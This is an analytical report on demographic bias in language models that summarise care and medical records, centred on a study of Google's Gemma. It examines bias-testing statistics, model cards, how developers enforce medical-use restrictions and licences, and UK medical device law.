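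Refusals complicate comparisons between generations, because a company can make a new model more cautious. In the study by Wyer and colleagues, GPT-5 without extra instructions refused 11.5% of the prompts about women and 0.6% of those about men. Many of those prompts invited insults, so a refusal may well have been the best response. But the refusals removed some of the completions most likely to be demeaning, which probably made GPT-5's remaining text about women look better. In a care service, a model that refused to summarise certain people's records could cause delays for them even if its finished summaries were fair.

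**The minimum detectable effect.** Because a small test can miss a real bias, Young and Matthews calculate the smallest real difference that a test would have an 80% chance of finding:

2.80 × s / √n

Here n is the number of matched pairs, and s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, a measure of how much those differences vary across pairs. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance.

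A test could check whether Gemma 3 still uses fewer physical-health terms for women. The first Gemma used 674 fewer across 3,702 pairs of summaries, or about 0.18 per pair. This example assumes that s is 2 terms and that the model summarises both versions of each record once.

| Records tested | Smallest gap the test would probably find (terms per summary) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 |
| 617 | 0.23 |
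| 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 0.08 |

With 100 records, the test would probably miss a gap as large as the one Rickman found. If Google ran it and reported no significant difference, that would not be evidence that Gemma 3 had improved. Summarising each record several times, as Rickman did, would make s smaller. The value of 2 for s is only an illustration, and a real tester would first estimate s from a small trial.

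Vohra and Ravikiran tried to rule out a penalty of 0.067 places in the rankings, the size an earlier study of charitable aid had reported for one group. With extra data, they could do so for job applicants. For emergency patients, they could rule out only penalties above 0.232 places, so a penalty of 0.067 places is still possible.

The published record may also be skewed toward findings of bias. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies from 2021 to 2024 and reported that 22 had found bias. They warned that studies with negative results are less likely to be published. Their summary of the studies also describes four, not two, as finding minimal or no significant bias. Older models were probably biased more often than not, but 22 out of 24 is a poor baseline for judging whether newer models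 have improved.

### Outdated and still in use

Google released the first Gemma in February 2024. Rickman's article appeared 18 months later, when Gemma 3 was current.

Some tests can be much faster. Young and Matthews collected the answers for their wider study between 5 and 7 November 2026 and released the paper that month. Using the hosted models cost them less than $15. They could work this quickly because the cases were invented, so they needed no permission to use patients' records, and because a program could score the answers. A study like Rickman's, with confidential records and free text, will always take longer, so developers can reasonably expect only the quick tests to cover their current models.

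Researchers sometimes choose an old model because it is the one people can easily get. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write 9,600 nursing care plans for a heart patient whose age, sex, income, education and home area varied. The plans for patients on low incomes were 10% less likely to suggest changes to their surroundings, and those for older patients were a third more likely to cover pain. The team generated the plans in August 2025 and published in December, but OpenAI had first released GPT-4 in March 2023. Although the model was outdated, Microsoft still sold access to it through the cloud service the team used, and a hospital could have used it too.

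An old version of an open-weight model can stay in use indefinitely. Suppliers can have good reasons to keep it, since a new model may handle their instructions differently or need better hardware. A council or other deployer that takes validation seriously may also keep an old model longer, because it would have to validate the new version before switching.

Hosted models create the opposite problem. A council might unknowingly use a newer version than the one it tested, and a researcher might be unable to repeat a finding because the old version is no longer available. Knowing the version number isn't enough either, because settings also affect the answers. When Young and Matthews switched on step-by-step reasoning in one DeepSeek model, the model rated pain more than a third of a point higher on the Q-Pain cases and offered opioids less often. That shift was larger than any difference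 they found between patients on those cases.

The reply that a study tested an old model therefore doesn't settle who still uses that model or whether the new version has the same fault. Google could not easily have found out who still uses the first Gemma, because it has no list of the organisations that run it. None of the studies described here shows whether the fault remains, because none ran Rickman's summarising test on Gemma 3 or Gemma 4. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Young and Matthews paid seven cents for 3,120 answers from a hosted copy of Gemma 3. Summaries are longer than pain scores, but running the few hundred artificial case notes that Rickman published would probably cost no more than a few dollars.

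## Do model cards tell buyers what they need to know about bias?

A council that cannot run a bias test can at least read the card that the developer publishes with the model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed these cards because organisations were using models in medicine, hiring and policing with very little information about where the models failed. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, so it seems fair to judge Google's own cards by the standard they set.

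### What the original form asked for

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a card of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Under "factors", the developer names the groups and conditions that might affect performance and explains why it left any of them untested. Under "quantitative analyses", it gives separate results for each group and for combinations of groups.

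Separate results for each group matter because a good average can hide a bad result for one of them. Mitchell and colleagues point to car safety, where testers began using crash dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" uses a lawsuit to argue for reporting results by combinations of traits, such as race and sex together. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid and others failed to persuade a court that General Motors discriminated against Black women in hiring. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so the separate figures for sex and race looked fine. Similarly, a card that compared only women with men could fail to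 show that a model is vague about women in their eighties but not about younger women.

Under "intended use", the developer names the main uses and users, and the uses that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys. Their sample card for a program that detects smiles lists judging people's emotions as out of scope, since a careless buyer might try to use it that way.

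In the "ethical considerations" section, the developer must consider whether the model is meant to inform decisions about health or safety, and also whether anyone could use it that way. Google's reply to Rickman, that it had never suggested a medical use, addresses only the first question.

Mitchell and colleagues also wanted a new card with each release. Their other sample card covers a program that scores online comments for toxicity. It shows that the first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that the fifth version's results were much more even. They admitted that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and also recommended outside audits.

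### When the model has no particular task

The two sample cards each describe a program that does one job. The developer of a smile detector can count its errors for older men and compare them with its errors for everyone else, but a care summary has no single right answer to check it against.

The model card format can be adapted to text. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the developer of a translation program could compare its usual quality score across groups, and a developer could do something similar for summaries. But the developer would have to pick a task first, and developers of general-purpose models are reluctant to do that. Google states that Gemma is "not intended for any specific use case" and describes it as a starting point for other people's products. If a model has no particular use, it is hard to say which groups to test or which uses are out of scope. Developers have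 mostly used public benchmarks instead, which test for general stereotypes.

### Three Gemma cards

| | Gemma 1 (2024) | MedGemma 1 (2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | General warning and benchmark scores | Statement that tests found safe levels, without figures | General warning, no scores |
| Results by group | None | None | None |
| Medical use | Not mentioned | Not for direct clinical use, and needs validation | A medical test score, but no limit |
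| The LSE study | Not mentioned as of June 2026 | Not mentioned; last release note is from July 2025 | Not mentioned |

Google published *gemma 7b*, the model card for the first Gemma at the size Rickman tested, on Hugging Face, a website where people download open-weight models. Google lists summarising reports among the model's uses. It acknowledges that language models can reflect "socio-cultural biases" in their training text, and says the model's test results fell within acceptable thresholds under its internal policies, but does not give those thresholds.

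The card does contain a table of safety scores, including several for bias. On BBQ, a question-answering test that Anthropic also uses, Gemma correctly answered 92.54% of the ambiguous questions and 71.99% of the unambiguous ones. Other entries are almost impossible to interpret. The BOLD score, for example, is 49.08, with no indication of what it measures or whether higher is better.

Even the BBQ scores are overall figures. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of radiology products, give a formula for how much such a figure can hide. If S is the overall score and x is one group's share of the test, the group's score could be as low as

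S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

or zero, if the formula gives a negative number. This is the case in which every error falls on that group. Their example is a product that detects 84% of abnormalities in a set of patients of whom 47% are women. It might detect only 66% of those in women. By the same arithmetic, Gemma could have failed every clear question about age, provided that age made up less than 28% of them. Such an extreme is very unlikely, but a council buying software for older people cannot tell from the card how far from it Gemma was.

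It is unclear which model the scores are for. The Hugging Face card is for the base model, before Google trained it to follow instructions, but Google's own site gives identical scores for the instruction-following version.

That site's one real advantage is that it shows the scores for Gemma 1.0 beside those for the updated Gemma 1.1, the kind of comparison Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. The update raised the score on clear BBQ questions, which give enough evidence to answer, from 71.99% to 85.08%. It lowered the score on unclear ones, where the correct answer is that there isn't enough evidence, from 92.54% to 86.06%.

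In June 2026, ten months after Rickman's article, neither page mentioned it. The Hugging Face page showed 25,430 downloads of the base model in the previous month. Some of those were probably automated or repeated, but people were clearly still downloading the model, and they would not have learned of the study from its card.

The Gemma 4 card contains less about bias than the Gemma 1 card. Google DeepMind writes that it used evaluations "as reported in this card" to help reduce the risk of bias, but the card has no bias scores. The safety policies it lists cover child abuse, dangerous instructions, sexual content, hate speech and harassment. A summary that replaces "delirium" with "health complications" breaks none of them. Google DeepMind does compare Gemma 4 with Gemma 3 on mathematics, coding and other abilities, and reports that the largest model scored 61.3% on a test of medical questions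 with images. A council that switched from Gemma 1 to Gemma 4 hoping for less bias could not tell from the card whether the new model was less biased.

MedGemma's card is much clearer about medicine. Google tells developers to validate their products on data that represents the intended setting by age, sex, gender and medical condition, but it does not break down its own results this way. For bias and stereotyping, it reports only "safe levels of performance". To inform the release decision, a separate internal team also tested the model with questions it kept from the model's developers. This is good practice, but outsiders cannot check the outcome. Google's test on patient records used 200 questions about each of 19 artificial patients, which is far too few patients to compare women with men.

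Google has used the release notes at the end of MedGemma's model card to report a fault. In July 2025, it disclosed that a missing token had slightly degraded the model's performance on combined images and text, explained which tasks were affected, and announced the fix. It could report a finding of bias in the same format.

### How common the gaps are

Google's cards are fairly typical. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) checked ten cards from other developers against 43 ethical requirements, taken mostly from published AI guidelines. They chose five at random from cards that earlier studies had praised and five from popular models on Hugging Face. Together, the five praised cards met 13 of the requirements, and the five for popular models met 11. Almost all the cards described intended uses. Some noted that the model might be biased, but the cards gave almost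 no details of how developers had looked for bias or reduced it.

The sample of ten cards is small, and it probably favors better cards, because half of them had been recommended. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that some developers treat cards as marketing. They also partly blame Mitchell and colleagues' original form, in which ethical considerations are vague and come near the end. That form covers only 20 of the 43 requirements.

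Developers have become less open in general. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. The team had changed its criteria and added companies, so the two years are not strictly comparable, but most companies that appeared in both did worse. Google lost 6 points and finished in the middle group. (Klyman joined Google after the team had settled the scores.)

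IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may mean developers disclose more when their customers ask. Developers that release a model's files don't always disclose much about it. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30.

The index measures disclosure, so a high score does not mean that a company's models are fair. No company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which limits how far buyers can trust bias scores. BBQ's questions are public, and a model trained on them could score well without treating anyone more fairly.

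Buyers of specialised medical AI often have little more information about bias. Walston and colleagues found 545 published studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products. Researchers in 392 of the studies broke down their patients by sex, age or ethnicity, but only 77 of those studies also reported how well the product worked for those groups. Recent studies were not significantly more likely to include such results.

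*European Radiology* papers and model cards serve different readers, but comparing them is informative because group results are easier to produce for scans than for summaries. Regulators' documents can give just as little detail. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) examined the documents for 20 products approved in Japan and found that none gave the ethnicity, sex and age of the patients in the standalone tests. For 16 products, the only figure given was the number of cases.

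### From the developer to the social worker

Even if Google added Rickman's results to the Gemma card, the information would still have to pass through several organisations to reach anyone who reads a care summary.

Companies that host other developers' models may copy the model card or link to it. The chip maker NVIDIA does both. NVIDIA's *Gemma Model Card* repeats Google's bias scores for the first Gemma. NVIDIA's page for a later Gemma model says that NVIDIA did not develop the model and links to the original card. If Google added a warning to an original card, readers who followed a link to it would see the warning, but a copy would lack it until NVIDIA updated the copy.

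The software supplier chooses the model, so it knows which model card applies, but residents may never learn the model's name, as in Camden. Knowing only the developer would not be enough, because scores differ between versions, as they did between Gemma 1.0 and 1.1. If the supplier's instructions to the model change its bias, the figures in the card no longer describe the product the council is buying.

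The person at the council who buys the software is unlikely to be the manager who reads the summaries. Even if the buyer has studied the model card closely, the manager has only a paragraph about Mrs Smith. That manager would benefit from a specific instruction, such as to open the full record before deciding how urgent a woman's case is, because the summary may have left out a diagnosis. A general warning that language models can be biased would not help much.

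Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model could also use its card to seek a remedy. Mrs Smith could do so only if she knew that a model had summarised her notes and which one it was.

Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest making model cards machine-readable, like the component lists that some software companies supply with their products. A supplier's list would include the model and its version, so a council's systems could automatically check it against any new warning about that model. This would work only if suppliers kept the lists accurate, but it would save a council from finding and rereading the card for every tool it uses.

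### Warnings without figures

Even a card with little detail has some value. A council that reads Google's cards will learn that bias is possible and should be monitored, and MedGemma's card lists age and sex as things to check. Where developers publish scores on the same benchmark, buyers can compare models at no cost. Publishing more figures could do some harm if a council took a good result on another borough's records as proof that the model would work on its own records.

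But a general warning about bias applies to every language model, so it can't help a buyer choose between them. It also protects the developer more than the council, because the developer can point to the warning if something goes wrong, while the council never had a figure to help it know what to look for. Adding more benchmark scores would not necessarily solve this. Ghosh and Wilson found that 155 of the 189 papers on AI bias they reviewed never gave a working definition of bias. A developer that borrows a test from this research should therefore explain what a bad score would mean for the people concerned.

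A useful entry about Rickman's study would take only a few lines, less room than the table of benchmark scores. Google could give Rickman's counts of the word "unable", state that some summaries of women left out diagnoses that appeared in the men's, and advise users to check summaries against the full record. Google could publish this without conceding that Gemma is meant for medical use.

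## Are restrictions on medical use enforced?

A model card gives a council information about a model but doesn't restrict its use. Some developers' terms do forbid medical use, and a developer may cite such a ban when its model turns out to be biased. The ban protects patients only if the developer can find out who is breaking it and make them stop. How it can do this depends mainly on whether it runs the model itself or has let people download it.

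| Means of enforcement | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse or warn | Reaches every user | Reaches users until someone retrains the model |
| Monitoring use | Reaches customers whose requests the developer keeps | Reaches nobody |
| Suspending an account | Cuts the customer off at once | Has no effect, because running the model needs no account |
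| Withdrawing the model from a channel | Ends all use through that channel | Ends new downloads there but leaves existing copies working |
| Ending the licence | Works, because the developer can also close the account | Works only if the user deletes the files |

### Refusals and warnings

A model could enforce a ban on medical use by refusing medical requests, but current models hardly ever do. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) sent 41 models from eight developers questions about 19 mental health cases. The 35,055 answers named about 14 drugs, therapies and other interventions each, 494,328 in total, and recommended most of them. In a second test, 29 of the models rated long lists of treatments for the same cases. Only one of the 19,836 requests, to Claude Fable 5 about drugs for panic disorder, never produced a rating.

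By 2025, models had largely stopped stating their own limits when answering medical questions, but they still told people to see a doctor. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* reported that medical disclaimers fell from 26.3% of answers in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The team counted only statements that the model is not a doctor or cannot give medical advice, and deliberately left out advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) included such advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers told the patient to consult a professional. The advice was stronger for more urgent cases.

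Flathers and colleagues measured both kinds of warning in newer models. Across all the answers, 85% advised seeing a professional and 11% said the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The first figure may be somewhat high because a language model did the counting. In a sample that was also checked by hand, people found such advice in 74% of answers, compared with 85% for the model.

Disclaimers have also declined less uniformly than the yearly averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health and 0.3% of those on drug safety. OpenAI's later models gave fewer, and GPT-4.5 gave none. But xAI's Grok 3 also gave none in early 2025, while its successor Grok 4.6 gave one in 40% of its answers to people describing their own mental health. Of the 41 models Flathers and colleagues tested, 21 gave disclaimers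 in fewer than 2% of answers, and one, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave them in 91%. A supplier that changes models could therefore add or remove a warning unintentionally.

The models' answers also depended on who seemed to be asking. Flathers and colleagues wrote each case as a clinician's note, a relative's description and a message from the patient. The models recommended seeing a professional in 95% of answers to patients and relatives, but in only 66% of answers to clinicians. They also gave clinicians doses more often, in 80 of 211 mentions of antipsychotic drugs for obsessive-compulsive disorder, compared with 4 of 82 for patients and relatives.

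This is mostly sensible, since psychiatrists don't need advice to consult a psychiatrist, but it works against a ban on clinical use. The team used Google's models through Google's API, whose terms forbid use in clinical practice. Gemini 3.7 Flash still answered the clinicians' questions, advising them to consult a professional in 54% of its answers and almost never saying that it was unqualified. Google cannot rely on the model to refuse clinicians if it wants to prevent this use.

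All three studies used single messages, so they could not show whether warnings fade as a conversation goes on. A lawsuit filed against OpenAI in July 2026 alleges that ChatGPT first told a man to see a physician, then dropped the warning in later conversations and played down the symptoms of a near-fatal blood clot in his lung, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. Tests with longer conversations could show whether the alleged pattern is common.

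The studies also tested models on requests for advice, whereas Rickman requested summaries. A summary of Mrs Smith's notes already goes to a professional, so telling the reader to consult one would be useless.

### OpenAI's rule on tailored advice

A developer can reword its terms without changing the model. On 29 October 2025 OpenAI published a usage policy that barred people from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Many users concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. The CTV News headline *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice* gave the same impression, although the article included OpenAI's denial.

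Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied on 3 November that this was not a new change to the terms and that "Model behavior remains unchanged", according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* (2025). He was right about the terms, because the previous policy, from January 2025, had already forbidden tailored medical advice without review by a qualified professional, listing such advice among activities that could significantly impair other people's safety, wellbeing or rights.

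If the model behaved as before, the new wording could protect patients only by changing what users did. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) quoted Brenda Leong, a lawyer who thought that OpenAI meant to shift responsibility to users. OpenAI did not answer the reporter's question about its intent. A company that keeps offering health information to the public while forbidding "medical advice" leaves patients to work out the difference between them.

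The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, is clearer about whom the rule covers. It forbids "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without appropriate professional involvement. The rule does not apply to a patient who asks ChatGPT about a rash. A company that sells an automated symptom checker without a clinician's involvement would break it. OpenAI also forbids customers from automating high-stakes actions in medicine and essential government services without human review. A note summariser for social workers probably falls outside both rules, since it gives no advice and a person reads the result.

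Until October 2022, companies building on OpenAI's models had to get its approval in advance, according to the policy's change log. In November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring them even to register their applications, and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead. Reviewing every application would be a huge task today, but reviewers could ask a supplier what its product is for, which is hard to tell from the text passing through a model.

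### Monitoring and suspension

Google's *Additional usage policies* describe how the company monitors the Gemini API. Google keeps prompts and answers for 55 days, and automated systems scan for violations such as hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Staff may review a project that repeatedly looks suspicious. Google may then email the customer, limit or suspend its access, or, for serious violations, close its account.

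Those examples all involve harmful content. Clinical use is different because the text may be harmless and only its purpose breaks the rule. A discharge summary for a real hospital patient looks much like one for a patient a software company invented for a demonstration. Google could probably build a detector for large volumes of patient records, but someone would then have to read some of those records to confirm how the model was being used, and patients might reasonably object to that more than to the summary itself.

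Developers may not be able to check some customers' prompts. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, in 2025 Google limited prompt logging for abuse monitoring to customers without an invoiced billing account, and those customers could apply to opt out. A hospital that paid by invoice would not have had its prompts logged for this purpose.

Developers do suspend customers for violations they care about. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended Delphi, a start-up whose chatbot imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips*. In November 2025 OpenAI cut off FoloToy, a toymaker whose talking teddy bear ran on GPT-4o. Researchers at the Public Interest Research Group, a US consumer organisation, had found that the bear would explain how to light matches and discuss sexual fetishes,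 as Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reported.

OpenAI told Fox Business that it monitors and enforces its rules for every company using its API. But it suspended FoloToy about a week after the researchers published, and their testing seems to have caught a problem that OpenAI's monitoring had missed. The bear was easy to test because anyone could buy one and talk to it. A council's note summariser would be harder to test because it isn't sold in shops, and an outsider would need both access to it and suitable records.

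There seems to be no documented case of a developer cutting off a hospital, council or medical software supplier for breaking a restriction on medical use, though this could have happened without becoming public. Developers have a practical reason to avoid it, since suspending a supplier could leave all its councils without a working product overnight.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), legal scholars Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms of use for a model by the end of 2024. The only enforcement they found was the suspension of some accounts.

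### The withdrawal from AI Studio

Google's fastest known action over Gemma followed a politician's complaint. At a US Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn told a Google vice-president that Gemma had fabricated a story about the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma had also invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her and supplied links to news articles that did not exist. She alleged a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures", asked what Google had done to find and remove political bias in Gemma, and told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it.

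On 31 October, Google said publicly that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, its website for developers. "We never intended this to be a consumer tool or model", it said, according to VentureBeat. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, saying this was to prevent confusion, but developers could still use the model through the API. TechCrunch noted that Google's post did not address the specifics of Blackburn's letter.

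Google enforced Gemma's intended use by removing it from AI Studio, which went further than anything the company announced after Rickman's study. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter* (2025) reported that AI Studio had already required users to declare that they were developers, but evidently that had not kept others out. Removing the model kept them out but did not correct it, so a company building on Gemma through the API could still have passed the same false accusation on to its customers. Google's post also did not answer the allegation of political bias.

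Blackburn had much weaker evidence of bias than Rickman. Her letter described false stories about two conservatives but didn't compare them with what Gemma would invent about liberals. Rickman used matched pairs of records and compared Gemma with three other models. Yet Google removed Gemma from a channel within two days of the hearing. After Rickman's article, it promised to examine the findings, and no withdrawal was reported.

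There are some good reasons for the difference. An invented criminal accusation is plainly false and has a named victim, while the fault in a vague summary is visible only when it is compared with another summary. Blackburn's complaint also concerned Gemma 3, the current generation, so Google could not reply that she had used an old model. Closing access to Gemma through AI Studio suited the problem she raised, because people who mistook Gemma for an ordinary chatbot were using it there. A supplier of care software would more likely use the API or download the model, so the same step would have done little for Mrs Smith.

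Google could have addressed Rickman's finding by no longer offering the first Gemma for download, but people were still downloading it from Hugging Face in June 2026. A senator's power to summon Google's executives to a hearing probably also influenced how the company responded.

### Files on a council's own server

In its terms for the older Gemma models, Google reserves the right to restrict "(remotely or otherwise)" any use that it reasonably believes breaks those terms. The phrase suggests that Google can block use remotely. It can do so for a model it hosts by refusing to answer requests.

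A downloaded copy has no such switch. The program that loads the files and produces the text often comes from somebody other than Google, and it can run offline without contacting Google. Google could switch off a copy remotely only if the program required Google's authorization for each use, and a council could avoid this by using a program without that requirement.

The word "otherwise" leaves Google with legal means. Google may end the agreement with anyone who breaks it, who must then delete every copy of Gemma and of any model derived from it. Google would first have to learn of the breach, and then trust the user to delete the files or persuade a court to order it. Under the terms, disputes go to the courts of Santa Clara County, California, even if the user is an English council.

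A court might not side with Google even then. Henderson and Lemley argue that such a licence depends on copyright in the thing licensed, and that copyright probably does not protect a model's weights, the numbers in its files. Google might still rely on the agreement as a contract, but only against those who accepted it. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) add that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless users had notice of them. They also point out that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect a breach or put it right.

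Open image generators such as Stable Diffusion come with licences that forbid harassing or exploiting people, yet people have regularly used such models to make sexual images of others without their consent. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued over this, though San Francisco's city attorney had brought a case against website owners. Since developers had not sued over such serious abuse, they are unlikely to sue over a council's use of a model for case notes.

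*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) argues that a policy can encourage responsible use even if the developer never enforces it, and that companies will probably comply with the policies on open-weight models because breaking them carries a legal risk. This seems plausible for councils, which have lawyers and are wary of breaching terms. But terms can deter a use only if they clearly forbid it, and the older Gemma policy does not clearly forbid summarising care notes.

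### Gemma 4's licence

In April 2026 Google dropped even these restrictions for its newest open-weight model, Gemma 4. It released the model under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the work for any purpose. When Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January, 61.4% had permissive licences like this one and only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. They conclude that Apache 2.0 grants such broad rights that a separate policy limiting use would conflict with it.

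Google's *Gemma 4* announcement of 2 April 2026 gives three reasons: people can modify the models "however they see fit", run them privately on their own machines without depending on a cloud company, and get a familiar licence "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service".

These advantages matter for health and social care. Private use on a local machine made Rickman's research possible, and a small supplier can understand Apache 2.0 without hiring a lawyer to interpret a clause on "unfair or adverse impacts". Google also lost little practical control, because it could hardly have enforced the old terms against someone running a downloaded copy.

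The change has more effect on how Google can respond when somebody finds a bias. Google can still say that it did not design or test Gemma 4 for medical use, and it can advise against such use, but it cannot say that the licence forbids it. It is also a little harder for Google to claim that it never suggested such use, since its announcement invites any "public institution looking to provide more effective, efficient, and localized services" to build with Gemma. Inviting public bodies in general is not the same as suggesting that they summarise medical records, but an English council could fairly think that it was invited.

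Apache 2.0 leaves users to decide whether the model suits their purpose, and it disclaims any warranty. Someone who thinks deployers should validate models can accept that arrangement if Google tells deployers what to look for. The licence doesn't include that information, and Gemma 4's card has no bias scores.

### One supplier, three models

Suppose a company sells councils an online tool that summarises care notes. Social workers check the summaries and managers read them. The company first runs Gemma 1 on its own machines, then replaces it with Gemma 4, and later moves to a Gemini model through Google's API.

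| Model | Does the supplier break a term? | Who would know? | What could Google do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, own machines | Probably not by summarising, but possibly by failing to pass on Google's terms | The supplier, and a council that asked | End the licence and demand deletion, if someone reported a breach |
| Gemma 4, own machines | No, because the licence has no limits on use | Nobody, as there is no breach to discover | Publish a warning or a better version |
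| Gemini API | Probably not, unless the work counts as "clinical practice" | The supplier, and Google if it looked | Email the supplier, limit its access, suspend it or close its account |

The most likely breach of Gemma 1's terms concerns distribution rather than medical use. Google counts offering the model's functions over the internet as distribution, so the supplier must write Google's use restrictions into its contract with the council, tell the council that they apply, and provide a copy of the terms. Google has no way of noticing if the supplier fails to do this. If the supplier complies, the council learns that the product runs on Gemma, which would have helped any council that had heard of Rickman's study.

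That duty no longer applies with Gemma 4. Its Apache 2.0 licence sets conditions for passing on copies of the model, but a supplier that runs the model on its own machines passes on only the summaries, so it could sell the product without naming Gemma. The licence would also allow it to add a feature that suggests diagnoses, although medical device law might well apply.

The Gemini API gives Google the most power and information. If the supplier added treatment advice, it would clearly break the ban, and Google could cut it off within minutes. But the scans Google describes are for other things, so Google would probably find out only if a customer, journalist or researcher complained.

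The supplier could also use Gemma 4 through Google's API instead of downloading it. In April 2026, Dawid_M asked on Google's developer forum which rules then apply (*GEMMA API. Important question*). Someone who appears to work for Google replied that the API's terms govern such use, but not the use of downloaded files. The ban on clinical practice would therefore apply when Google runs the model to summarise notes, but not when the supplier runs the same model on the same notes. If Google suspended the supplier for clinical use, the supplier could download Gemma 4 and continue without breaking any of Google's terms, and Google would be unable to see what it was doing.

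## Does a stated intended use settle who is responsible in law?

Google's licence for Gemma 4 would let a supplier add a feature that suggests diagnoses, but the supplier would have to comply with medical device law. That law depends heavily on what a company says its product is for, so a developer's statement that its model is not for medical use can have legal effect. Such a statement doesn't settle everything, because regulators also look at the company's other claims, and councils and hospitals have duties not to discriminate that no developer's statement can remove.

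### How software becomes a medical device

In Britain, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), reproduces the legal test in its guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026). A product's intended purpose is the use its maker describes on the label, in the instructions or in promotional material, including websites and sales presentations.

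This test works well for a thermometer, because its stated purpose matches its use. It works less well for a general-purpose model, which can summarise a shopping list or suggest a diagnosis, depending on what the user types. Its developer can truthfully market it for no particular purpose. On a plain reading of the definition, the model then has no medical purpose, even if thousands of people use it for one.

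A supplier that sold a Gemma-based tool for spotting dementia in case notes would be the manufacturer of a medical device, whatever Google said about Gemma. Google would become a manufacturer only if it made medical claims itself, which explains why its MedGemma terms require customers to avoid anything that might lead a regulator to treat Google as one.

Whether a product is a medical device affects its maker's legal duties on bias. In *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, a government response to an advisory council, the MHRA states that the general safety requirements for devices cover the risk of bias. Manufacturers must document evidence that they meet those requirements for the product's intended use. The maker of a product that is not a device has no such duty under device law.

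The checks are also stricter for higher risk classes. The maker of a device in Class I, the lowest risk class, can declare that it complies. An outside body must certify devices in Class IIa and above. Software that supplies "decisive information" for a diagnosis belongs in Class IIa.

### The MHRA on disclaimers and misuse

Ambient voice products listen to a conversation and turn it into text, and many then summarise it with a language model. Magic Notes, which Newcastle's social workers use, is one of them. The MHRA explains when such products count as medical devices by describing nine imaginary examples.

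One product generates summaries and has an optional "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses and treatments. Its manufacturer says the product is purely administrative and warns on screen that the insights do not replace traditional diagnosis. The MHRA still counts it as a medical device because the interface and sales material promote the feature. A general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not help a manufacturer that makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

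A maker's claims can also turn an administrative product into a device. Two of the imaginary products have the same function, summarising a conversation between a clinician and a patient. The one sold as a way to save paperwork is not a device, but the one whose maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" is. This makes some sense, since clinicians may rely more on a summary if the maker tells them it guides diagnosis. But device law would apply to only one of the products even if both ran on a model with Gemma's fault.

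The MHRA also expects makers to first design out risks, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, then add other protections, and only then consider warnings, which it calls "the lowest level of risk reduction". For instance, a company selling a tool meant only for taking notes might stop it from answering a user who asks for a diagnosis. Makers should also consider what a reasonable user would expect, given how they have designed and presented the product.

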